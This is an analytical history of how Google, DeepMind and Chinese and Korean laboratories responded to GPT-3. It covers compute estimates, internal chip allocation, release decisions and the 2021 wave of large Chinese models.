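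Companies with money could build such models more easily. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so it took a very large risk by spending a few million dollars on a training run. Rethink Priorities is 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company that works on machine learning and has more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. DeepMind and Google had plenty of chips and engineers, and Rethink Priorities thinks they were held back instead by not appreciating how useful such a model would be.

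### How the forecasts of imitation fared

In August 2020, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper appeared, the essayist Gwern wrote in an online discussion that nobody had announced a new dense model at least as large as Turing-NLG. Gwern left out GShard, a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, because it activates only a small part of its network for each token. One reader objected that GShard was still an enormous model and should not be dismissed.

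Even without GShard, 86 days was too soon to expect a response. By Cottier's estimates, a rival that started work on the day of publication and moved as fast as OpenAI would have finished training after 92 days. It would then have had to test the model and write a paper.

On 26 October, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern updated the count to 152 days, still with no rival dense model larger than Turing-NLG. The absence of a larger model was more informative by then, because a determined laboratory would have had time to train one. Gwern wondered whether DeepMind or Google was already working on an even larger model, but thought both too sceptical of scaling. DeepMind finished Gopher, which was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, within about two months, so the public count, though correct, was a poor guide to the laboratories' unpublished work.

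Gwern also proposed a future test of whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" would take up scaling. The list included Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and EleutherAI. By the end of 2021, Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Huawei and Baidu, none of which was on the list, had all published models with more parameters than GPT-3. An editorial note added to the essay in October 2025 gives "Roughly, yes" as the answer to its question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race. The note does not address whether the race would have come without GPT-3.

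Some participants in a workshop on GPT-3 held on 14 October 2020 expected faster imitation than Gwern did. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, they suggested that developers might have only a six- to nine-month advantage before others could reproduce their results. The report does not name these participants or make clear when the six to nine months begin.

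The forecast window runs from November 2020 to February 2021 if counted from the GPT-3 paper, and Gopher falls within it. Counting from the workshop moves the window to April to July 2021, when Naver and AI21 Labs finished their models. The forecast was fairly accurate about when capable companies could match GPT-3, but much too short for when ordinary researchers could get access to an equivalent. Participants also predicted that normal technical progress would make GPT-3 steadily easier to replicate, which the sevenfold fall in cost by 2022 supports.

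### What the order of events can establish

Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG all came before GPT-3, so the industry's move towards larger language models had begun without it. Many of GPT-3's successors finished training within a few months in the middle of 2021, which limits how much the laboratories that built them could have encouraged each other.

That cluster is what one would expect if GPT-3 had changed minds in the summer and autumn of 2020, but better chips and tools also arrived at about the same time. NVIDIA announced the A100 chip in May 2020, two weeks before the GPT-3 paper, and laboratories had to wait for supplies. In April 2021 a team led by NVIDIA researchers published a method for combining several ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. EleutherAI and the developers of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, OPT-175B and BLOOM all relied on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. A laboratory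 that had wanted a very large model since 2019 might also have finished one in 2021, because the tools and chips were not good enough until then.

A rough extrapolation supports the same conclusion. The largest dense model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that rate, somebody would have reached 175 billion around January 2021, about eight months after GPT-3, and Gopher arrived at almost exactly that time. This extrapolation uses only two data points, however, and continuing the trend required somebody to approve a budget about ten times larger at each step. Managers who agree to spend a few hundred thousand dollars may refuse to spend several million.

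The list also includes only public models, so it leaves out any secret government projects and all the proposals that companies rejected. If GPT-3 persuaded ten laboratories to consider building a large model and eight decided against it, the list would show only two models.

No known rival was close to publishing a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did in May 2020, whatever OpenAI's staff had feared that spring. Cottier's earliest finishing date for a rival of this size is about October 2020, for PanGu-α, which was much weaker than GPT-3. The first rival better than GPT-3 came in December. If several laboratories had been within weeks of a comparable model when OpenAI published, at least one of them would probably have announced it by that autumn.

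## How did Google and DeepMind respond?

Google and DeepMind had both begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared. Afterwards each trained a model bigger than GPT-3, and people who worked on those projects gave GPT-3 some of the credit. Neither opened its model to the public at the time. Google's executives treated chatbots as an emergency only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

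Google did much of its work on language models in Google Brain, a research group that also supplied technology for the company's products. DeepMind, in London, was best known for programs that taught themselves to play games. Both laboratories belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but they had separate managers and research plans until they merged in 2023.

### Google before GPT-3

In 2018 Google researchers published BERT, a Transformer that learns by predicting hidden words in a text, and by the end of 2019 Google was using it to interpret search queries. T5 followed in October 2019. People normally fine-tuned BERT and T5 for one task at a time, so a team that wanted better search results had little reason to train an enormous model and prompt it with examples.

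Google also had a chatbot, called Meena. Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project around 2018 while working as an engineer on YouTube, according to Fox Business' March 2023 news report *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google first described Meena in a paper in January 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations.

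Meena is a useful guide to how much computing Google would spend on a language model before GPT-3. The database that Cottier used puts its training compute at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's and more than three times T5's. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of Meena's size would use that much only after processing

1.1 × 10²³ / (6 × 2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹² tokens

which means more than a hundred passes through the same conversations. OpenAI, with about three times the compute, trained a model 67 times larger on about 4 percent as many tokens. Even allowing for the uncertainty in such estimates, Google was evidently willing to pay for a run not far short of GPT-3's before it had seen GPT-3. It put the compute into a small model.

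Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, wanted much bigger models and was talking about a trillion parameters as early as 2017, before OpenAI had published the first GPT. Google let him pursue size through sparse models, whose compute grows much more slowly than their parameter count. He co-wrote the papers on GShard and on Switch Transformer, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Google published in January 2021. But the company had not yet paid to train a dense model of more than 11 billion parameters.

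### The market for chips

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI during the work on GPT-2 and the start of GPT-3, then moved to Google and led its work on large language models. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the chips and the people who had invented the technology, and he expected Shazeer to build such a model first.

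After he changed employers, Luan learned why this had not happened. Google Brain allocated chips through an internal market called the Brain Credit Marketplace. Each researcher could exchange a credit for chips, at a rate that varied with supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Luan thought a research leader should move resources towards whatever was working best. He said that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the chips it designs for machine learning, "they would have destroyed us".

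Such a market can block a project that many people like. Suppose a researcher has 100 colleagues and needs at least 20 of them to give up their chips. If each colleague has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of finding enough volunteers is about 0.2 percent. If a competitor's success raises each colleague's chance to 30 percent, the chance of finding enough rises to about 99 percent. Real colleagues influence each other, so the change would be less abrupt. But a demonstration has to persuade many people in a laboratory that works this way, whereas at OpenAI it had to persuade only a few managers.

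Luan spent about a year at Google before he co-founded the start-up Adept in January 2022, so he was probably there for most of 2021. He saw the market operating after GPT-3 came out, and inferred that it had held Google back in 2019 and 2020. If his description is right, GPT-3 did not immediately lead Google Brain to change how it allocated chips.

Luan is a valuable witness because few people have seen both companies from the inside, but his account also flatters him. He told Latent Space that OpenAI won because it focused on a few big bets, and that he had spent a lot of his time there pushing for that approach.

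Some large training jobs did get the chips they needed. VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics* reports that Google trained GShard on 2,048 TPUs in 2020. Meena's run was also large. The market probably made very large runs slow and difficult to arrange, but not impossible.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, also thinks the company spent too little on scale. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Stanford eCorner's transcript of a talk at the university, he said that Google "for sure messed up". He said it had not taken the Transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017, had not necessarily invested in scaling up compute, and was too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", which Brin called a very smart insight, and he noted that some of the people responsible had come from Google.

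Company founders rarely admit to mistakes this large, but the admission was easier for Brin to make in December 2025 than it would have been earlier, because he could add that Google's chips, data centres and long history of research had helped it recover. He had also given up his executive role at Alphabet in December 2019, so he was not running the company when GPT-3 appeared.

Brin's remarks do not establish whether GPT-3 influenced Google. He said that Google underinvested "for a number of years" from 2017, but he did not mention GPT-3 or say when the underinvestment ended. If it continued well past 2020, GPT-3 did not end it. He also told the same audience that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the last decade or so.

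### Chatbots that stayed inside Google

Google's reluctance to release its chatbots is better documented than its use of chips. After publishing the Meena paper, the team wanted to give the chatbot at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told reporters that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US Department of Defense. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

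Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and compute. From 2020 he and De Freitas looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demonstration.

In May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference. He played two recorded conversations in which it answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai, which suggests that Google had not long planned to feature LaMDA prominently. Pichai later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google, but he did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company,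 Character.

Google had more to lose from an embarrassing product than OpenAI did. Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, and Fox Business reports that executives worried about damage to that business and to Google's reputation. Many of Fox Business's sources are anonymous or had left the company, and some were frustrated by Google's refusals to release more widely. However, a spokesman confirmed that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons, and said that a research prototype was a long way from a product people could safely use every day.

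OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but Google did not follow its example. Google had not followed OpenAI's earlier precedent of partially releasing GPT-2 either.

### What GPT-3 changed at Google

Iulia Turc, a software engineer who had worked with BERT at Google, doubted that GPT-3's size, generality and improved results had surprised leading researchers. "I think it was impressive from an engineering point of view," Turc told Cottier. Turc also thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. Google had the resources to do it even before OpenAI, but Turc did not know whether it would have been a priority.

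Researchers who found GPT-3 unsurprising could still use it to win an argument about priorities. Turc's answers are consistent with an organisation where specialists broadly believed in scaling but nobody had decided to fund it.

Turc answered in 2022, apparently before ChatGPT's release and so without knowing how popular chatbots would become. But GPT-3 had been out for about two years by then, and hindsight could have made it seem more predictable than it had been. Turc was also only one of many people who worked on language models at Google, and did not claim to know what its managers were planning.

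Two critics of large language models remember the industry moving quickly in 2020. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, and others began writing the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the models' risks that autumn. Bender said in Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) that all the big companies already seemed to be putting a lot of resources into scaling. Gebru recalled a "rush to build larger and larger language models" in an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure.

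Both women were describing the period just after GPT-3 became famous, so their memories are consistent with a strong reaction to it. But GShard, T5 and Turing-NLG could have given the same impression. Neither says in these remarks how much of the rush she saw at Google. Gebru was well placed to see it, and her account makes it unlikely that Google Brain ignored the trend.

PaLM provides the most direct evidence of GPT-3's influence. When Google announced the model in April 2022, its researchers credited GPT-3 with first showing that large language models could do few-shot learning. In their paper, they described PaLM as an attempt to learn more about how scale affects that ability. GPT-3 had made that question prominent, and PaLM was the same general kind of model.

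Researchers routinely credit earlier work, so crediting GPT-3 does not prove that it persuaded anyone to pay for PaLM. According to Luan, Shazeer already had a next-token predictor of his own. Shazeer and Luan co-wrote the PaLM paper with many others, including Jacob Devlin, the first author of BERT. Google could therefore draw on its own earlier research and on what Luan had learned at OpenAI, as well as on the published example of GPT-3.

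PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3 and 23 times as much as Meena. In the data Cottier used, training compute for language models was already growing about sixfold a year before GPT-3. At that rate, it would have risen 29-fold in the 22 months between the Meena paper and the end of PaLM's training. Google's largest dense runs therefore grew no faster than the earlier trend, although a comparison of only two models isn't conclusive, and Meena used an unusually large amount of compute for its time.

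GPT-3 probably changed what Google chose to build with its compute more than how much it was willing to spend. In January 2020 its most expensive language model was a small chatbot. By the end of 2021 it had trained PaLM, a dense model of 540 billion parameters that could attempt many tasks from a prompt. Google's specialists may not have needed to change their beliefs much to build such a model, but somebody had to make it a priority. The purpose stated in the PaLM paper suggests that GPT-3 helped make it one.

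### How Gopher began

A small group at DeepMind started scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper, according to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun soon after he arrived. They wanted large models for AI safety research. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI require a system to explain itself to people, or to break a hard question into parts that people can check, and researchers can test these ideas only on a model that uses language well.

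Irving said that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". He did not make clear whether the push came from private knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the publicity in July. His wording suggests that GPT-3 helped an existing project win support from the rest of DeepMind. It is less clear whether, without GPT-3, the group would have trained a model of Gopher's size later or stopped at a smaller one.

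DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. The run began at least five months after the GPT-3 paper and three months after GPT-3 became famous. Gopher's builders had already been working on language models for about a year, but they could still have chosen its size with GPT-3 in mind.

DeepMind trained Gopher with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. That was a large amount, but not surprising for the laboratory that had built AlphaGo Zero. On 1 October 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", according to a list of court documents published by Internal Tech Emails. DeepMind probably redirected compute it already had access to, though its internal budgets are not public.

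Irving took part in the work he described, and giving GPT-3 some of the credit made his own group look less independent. Like Turc, he apparently answered before ChatGPT was released. His account is probably the best evidence about DeepMind, but it is one sentence from one person, who may not have seen how senior managers made their decision.

The early start is also weaker evidence against OpenAI's influence than it seems, because GPT-2 had been public for eight months when Irving moved, and he had used it in his research at OpenAI. DeepMind's group may have been responding to GPT-2, or to what Irving and other new colleagues had learned elsewhere. If so, GPT-3 strengthened an effort that OpenAI had already helped inspire.

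### Why Hassabis doubted language models

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it at the time, had long doubted that language alone could make a machine intelligent. DeepMind's original business plan included the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis explained his doubts to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), an extract of which appeared in UX Magazine.

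Hassabis first worried about the grounding problem, in which a computer can store the sentence "a dog has legs" without knowing which part of a picture shows the legs. He thought people had to pick things up to understand weight, not just read about it. He expected an intelligent machine to need experience too, either in a robot's body or in a game-like simulation. DeepMind's work on games followed from this view.

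Hassabis also thought that human life was too varied for any collection of text to cover, and he had expected a model trained on the whole internet to be "pathetic". A few years earlier he would have guessed that capturing the range of possible human behaviour required perhaps 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, a little over 10¹³, and converting words to bits would barely narrow the gap of 37 powers of ten. Yet training on a few trillion tokens captured most of what he had in mind.

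Hassabis accepts that he was wrong on both points, but he does not say in the extract when he changed his mind. Much of the evidence he describes must have come from models later than GPT-3. He now thinks that language models gain some grounding from people paid to test and rate their answers, and the GPT-3 of 2020 had no such training. It had also processed only 300 billion tokens, about 2 percent of 14 trillion.

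Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The conversations in the extract took place after ChatGPT, when people were already asking why DeepMind had fallen behind, and an honest error about the nature of intelligence is a more attractive explanation than poor management. The business plan is stronger evidence of Hassabis's doubts because he wrote it before anyone knew how language models would turn out.

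DeepMind trained Gopher while its leader, Hassabis, held at least some of these doubts. Managers could approve the project without believing that a language model would lead to general intelligence, since the model would be useful for safety research and would show that DeepMind could match OpenAI. GPT-3 therefore only had to make a large language model worth some of DeepMind's compute, and did not have to change Hassabis's theory of intelligence.

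### Godwin's explanation

Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks the reasons DeepMind didn't build GPT-3 had more to do with how the laboratory worked. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT's release, he assumed that DeepMind had the technical ability and resources, but argued that GPT-3 was the wrong sort of project for it.

DeepMind's famous projects had clear goals. Researchers could see whether a program beat the best Go players, and they could compare a predicted protein structure with the real one. GPT-3 had no goal that clear. Nobody knew how much training it would need before it became interesting, and Godwin thought question-answering tests missed what was most striking about using it.

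DeepMind also valued papers in leading academic journals and conferences, whose reviewers often dismissed large engineering projects as lacking novelty. Relatively few of the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper had a traditional elite background in academic machine learning. Godwin thought a laboratory that judged itself by its publications was unlikely to risk large sums on a project with no clear prospect of appearing in *Nature* or *Science*. OpenAI cared more about building systems that seemed intelligent to their users. It also had something to prove in 2019, when many people thought it lacked focus.

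Luan's memories of GPT-2 support part of this. He and Alec Radford described the model, an ordinary Transformer, so briefly that they expected senior figures in the field to hate the paper for its lack of novelty, but they published it anyway. Academic reviewers, however, were less hostile than Godwin suggests. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the GPT-3 paper and gave it a best paper award in December 2020. Godwin had to correct an earlier version of his essay that was wrong about GPT-3 and the major conferences.

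Godwin may also exaggerate how little OpenAI knew in advance, since it had the scaling laws. He wrote after the outcome was known, and he had a professional interest in how to organise scientific teams, which may have inclined him towards an organisational explanation.

Godwin's essay explains why DeepMind did not go first, but it does not discuss how quickly DeepMind followed. DeepMind finished Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, with its academic culture unchanged. GPT-3 had removed some of the obstacles that Godwin lists. Its success made a similar project less risky, and its scores gave DeepMind a target to beat, which can be especially useful to an organisation that likes well-defined goals.

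Gopher did not turn DeepMind into a language model company. On 30 November 2020, while the model was in training or about to finish, DeepMind announced AlphaFold's breakthrough in predicting protein structures. It said nothing publicly about Gopher for another year. *Book Review*, a blog post about Mallaby's book, argues that language models were never as central to Google's or DeepMind's strategy as to OpenAI's. This is the reviewer's interpretation, but it is consistent with what DeepMind chose to publicise.

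DeepMind also kept Gopher's training code, data and parameters private. Irving told Cottier this was to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm without further safety work. Here, too, GPT-3 seems to have affected which model the laboratory built but not to have led it to offer a similar service.

### The contrast with ChatGPT

Google's executives reacted far more strongly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 they issued a "Code Red" to focus the company on AI, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 news report. No comparable emergency order is known from 2020. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard.

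| | After GPT-3, in 2020 and 2021 | After ChatGPT, from December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management | No known emergency order | "Code Red" |
| Chatbots | No public access to LaMDA | Bard announced in under ten weeks |
| Research papers | Google continued to publish its methods | Stricter approval, especially for language models |
| Organisation | Google Brain and DeepMind separate | The two merged in 2023 |

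Bard relied partly on the LaMDA technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on, so Google could answer ChatGPT without waiting for a scientific advance. Google changed its mind about releasing technology it already had. It told Fox Business that it often reassessed the conditions for launching products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

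GPT-3 showed what a larger model could do, but most people saw it only through other users' posts. ChatGPT let anyone talk to a language model, and millions did so despite its mistakes. This was direct evidence of demand and of how many errors the public would tolerate. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business, particularly once Microsoft added the technology to Bing.

The contrast between Google's responses to GPT-3 and ChatGPT may be slightly overstated. Few outsiders know what Google's executives discussed in the summer of 2020, whereas reporters were watching the company closely by the end of 2022. Google had also been testing search products built on models like LaMDA since early 2022, and had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later dismissed, the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient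 caused internal controversy. Google was therefore already moving slowly towards a release before it sped up in response to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was built on a descendant of GPT-3, so OpenAI's earlier work eventually helped to change Google's release policy, though this took another product and two and a half years. In the meantime, GPT-3 influenced which models Google and DeepMind trained, but customers could not use PaLM or Gopher.

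## How did laboratories in China and South Korea respond?

In 2021 the South Korean search company Naver and the Chinese companies Huawei, Inspur and Baidu announced dense language models with more than 200 billion parameters. Their papers all credit GPT-3, and Naver's calls its model a Korean variant of GPT-3. But only some of these models received training comparable to GPT-3's, and Chinese laboratories already had state support and their own language models before GPT-3 appeared.

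*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, by the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023), is the fullest survey of the Chinese models. They studied 26 large models, including some for images and video, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. One of the models came out in 2020, 18 in 2021 and seven in 2022. All of them preceded ChatGPT, so it did not cause the surge in 2021. The sample leaves out some models and begins in 2020, so it doesn't show how fast Chinese work was growing before GPT-3.

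### Naver's Korean GPT-3

Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first GPT-3-like model to be announced after GPT-3, in May 2021. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) say in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* that they used the same Transformer design as OpenAI. They had a practical reason to train their own model, since Korean made up less than 0.02 percent of the characters in GPT-3's training data. They collected 562 billion tokens of mostly Korean text, nearly half of it from blogs, and wrote a new tokenizer because OpenAI's method breaks a single Korean character into three pieces.

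Naver announced a model with 204 billion parameters, but the paper covers versions with up to 82 billion. Naver trained the 82-billion version on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, using 1,024 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, and later continued to 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. The full training took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just under half of GPT-3's compute. At the same speed, training a 204-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 67 days. Naver could therefore have started its largest run as late as March 2021, though it must have begun collecting data and designing the tokenizer earlier.

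The results can't be compared directly with GPT-3's because the tests were in different languages, but they follow a similar pattern. Scores rose with model size on nearly every task. With 70 examples in the prompt, the 82-billion-parameter model classified film reviews correctly 88.2 percent of the time, close to the 89.7 percent of an older model fine-tuned for the task. In translation from Korean into English, it scored 10 on a standard measure, against 40 for a specialised system, perhaps because its training data contained so little English.

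Naver also followed OpenAI in how it offered its model. Kim and colleagues describe HyperCLOVA Studio, an interface modelled on OpenAI's that lets people who cannot program build prototypes by writing prompts. Naver had tried it on three applications inside the company. Google, which had far more experience with language models, was not offering LaMDA to outsiders at the time.

### PanGu-α and the cost of too little training

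Huawei announced PanGu-α in April 2021 with several partners, including Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) call GPT-3 "revolutionary" for applications, because users no longer had to label examples and retrain a model for each task. They say they built a Chinese model because OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 and because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English. They also copied the GPT-3 paper's method of scoring web pages for quality.

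Cottier estimated that PanGu-α finished training in about October 2020, which would make Huawei the fastest to respond. That date is probably too early. The training text includes web pages collected up to December 2020, and in 2021 Kim and colleagues described the largest version as ongoing work. If training ran into 2021, DeepMind's Gopher was the first known rival of GPT-3's size to finish training.

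Ding and Xiao report that Huawei stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens.

| | GPT-3 | PanGu-α |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 207 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²² |

Huawei would have needed about seven and a half times as much compute to train PanGu-α on as many tokens as GPT-3. Training on fewer tokens probably made the model worse, since DeepMind's revised scaling formula gives a loss of 2.19 for PanGu-α and 2.00 for GPT-3. The formula also gives 2.19 for a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 88 billion tokens, which needs about a seventh of PanGu-α's compute. Huawei had trained almost exactly that smaller model as part of the same project. These figures are only a rough guide to a Chinese model because the formula is based mostly on English text.

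There is some doubt about the 40 billion tokens. The training settings that Zeng and colleagues list for the largest model imply about 409 billion:

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 4.09 × 10¹¹

PanGu-α was trained in two phases of 130,000 steps each, with 2,048 passages per step in one phase and 1,024 in the other. Each passage had 1,024 tokens. By this count, PanGu-α used 60 percent more compute than GPT-3, and the formula gives it a slightly lower loss.

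Other details in the same paper support the smaller number, 40 billion tokens. The team wrote that its models were "still under-trained", and it published few-shot scores for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters but not for the largest. On web pages held back from training, the largest model's loss was only about 4 percent lower than the 13-billion version's. The formula predicts almost no gap if the large model saw 40 billion tokens and a gap of about 10 percent if it saw 409 billion. The large model should also have had an advantage on this test, because web pages made up 63 percent of its training mix and only 10 percent of the smaller one's. The listed settings may describe the run Huawei planned.

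Partway through, the team moved half of its 2,048 processors to other experiments. Ding and Xiao think limited computing power held back several Chinese models. They give a similar example from Alibaba, which planned to train PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 128 A100 chips for 120 days but stopped after 35.

Huawei may also have had less to gain from finishing the training. It had designed the Ascend processors and MindSpore software it used, and its researchers emphasized that both were Chinese. A model larger than GPT-3 could advertise them even if it was poorly trained.

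### Wu Dao, M6 and the trillion-parameter models

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute sponsored by the science ministry and the city's government, released its first Wu Dao language model in December 2020. Ding and Xiao call it China's first large-scale pre-trained model. It had 2.6 billion parameters, and BAAI and Tsinghua University trained it on 64 chips for two weeks. The training used about 0.2 percent of GPT-3's compute, so it didn't require a large budget.

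BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 in the summer of 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao think English-language reports overhyped it by calling it the largest language model ever trained. Wu Dao 2.0 was a collection of models, some for text and some for images, and no paper clearly describes one with 1.75 trillion parameters. Its main language model had a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse version with 198 billion. BAAI claimed record results on nine international tests, but differences in prompts may make some of its comparisons with GPT-3 unfair.

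The collection also included M6, a model for images and text that Alibaba built with Tsinghua. The first version, in March 2021, had 100 billion parameters. Alibaba followed it with versions of one trillion in May and 10 trillion in October. These were sparse models. The largest had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 chips, using about 2 percent of GPT-3's compute.

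Google's sparse models are a closer precedent for M6 and Wu Dao 2.0 than GPT-3 is. BAAI's reported parameter count for Wu Dao 2.0 was slightly higher than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer, which had come out that January. The two projects did not take their technical approach from GPT-3, though it may have made large models fashionable.

Sparse models had not reproduced the zero-shot and few-shot learning that made GPT-3 stand out, either. In *Yuan 1.0*, published that October, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no sparse model that had been used for either task. They were promoting their own dense model. Baidu's researchers, who had also built a dense model, similarly wrote that sparse models had not yet outperformed dense ones.

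### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, published the language model Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. Wu and colleagues call GPT-3 a milestone, and say that few researchers could reproduce it because OpenAI had used a cluster of 10,000 chips. They tried to make training more efficient by using fewer, wider layers than GPT-3 (76 instead of 96). When layers are split across chips, some chips sit idle while they wait for others to finish, and more layers mean more waiting. Inspur used 2,128 chips and ran them at 45 percent of their top speed, about twice the percentage reported for GPT-3.

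Yuan 1.0 has 245 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens of Chinese text. Some of that text came from web pages dated 2021, so the final training run probably began that year.

According to Ding and Xiao, Inspur's researchers put Yuan 1.0's training compute at 4,095 petaflop/s-days, 12 percent more than GPT-3's. That figure matches a count of eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, and the extra two apparently come from calculations repeated to save memory. By the usual count, Yuan 1.0 used about 15 percent less compute than GPT-3. It achieved the best results of its time on a set of Chinese tests and was probably similar to GPT-3 in quality.

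Baidu took a more independent approach. It had published its first ERNIE language model in 2019, and a Baidu team had studied scaling as early as 2017. In July 2021, *ERNIE 3.0*, the paper on a 10-billion-parameter version, praised GPT-3's few-shot abilities but objected that such models learned from plain text alone. Baidu added a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related. The paper also argued that models trained only to predict the next token do relatively badly when fine-tuned for tasks that require understanding a text, so Baidu combined next-token prediction with other kinds of training.

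Five months later Baidu scaled up this design 26-fold, to 260 billion parameters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that GPT-3 had shown that scaling up language models still had much potential, and that they wanted to find out what it would do for ERNIE. They also tried to fix two of GPT-3's weaknesses by training the model to judge whether a text was credible and to follow instructions about topic, length and sentiment.

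Ding and Xiao give two very different figures for the compute used to train Titan. Their text reports 28 days on 2,048 chips, almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3 used, while their table of models gives about a seventh as much. The figure in the text is more credible, because the table also clearly understates the compute for the smaller ERNIE 3.0, by a factor of about 10,000.

| Model | Who provided the computing or support | Compute compared with GPT-3 |
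|---|---|---|
| First Wu Dao language model | BAAI and Tsinghua | 0.2% |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, with support from Peng Cheng Laboratory | Probably 16% |
| HyperCLOVA, 82-billion version | Naver | 47% |
| M6, 10-trillion version | Alibaba | 2% |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 85% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Probably about 100% |

Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are the Chinese models from 2021 most likely to have matched GPT-3, and they appeared 17 and 19 months after its paper. Judging by parameter count alone, one would have concluded that China had caught up by April 2021.

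### State laboratories

The Chinese government plays a much larger part in the country's AI research than Western governments do in theirs, according to Ding and Xiao. They single out Zhejiang Lab (opened in September 2017), Peng Cheng Laboratory (March 2018) and BAAI (November 2018). China had traditionally paid for research through grants from its National Natural Science Foundation. The new laboratories instead pooled money, chips and researchers from government, universities and companies, which suited expensive models better. Peng Cheng Laboratory, for example, supplied Huawei processors for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

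All three laboratories opened before GPT-2 appeared, so OpenAI's models do not explain why China had them. BAAI then took two years to release a large language model, which came out six months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 may have influenced how the laboratories spent their money, but the delay could also reflect the time a new institute needs to hire people and buy equipment.

OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 partly to slow the spread of risky technology, but in China its restrictions seem to have strengthened the case for building rivals. GPT-3's interface was not available there. In an official video from 2021, a BAAI expert warned that if language models became an important strategic resource, such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade". He compared the development of large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release Chinese ones. His institute depended on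 government money, which gave him a reason to make the matter sound urgent, but Ding and Xiao found similar worries in the Chinese press and on social media.

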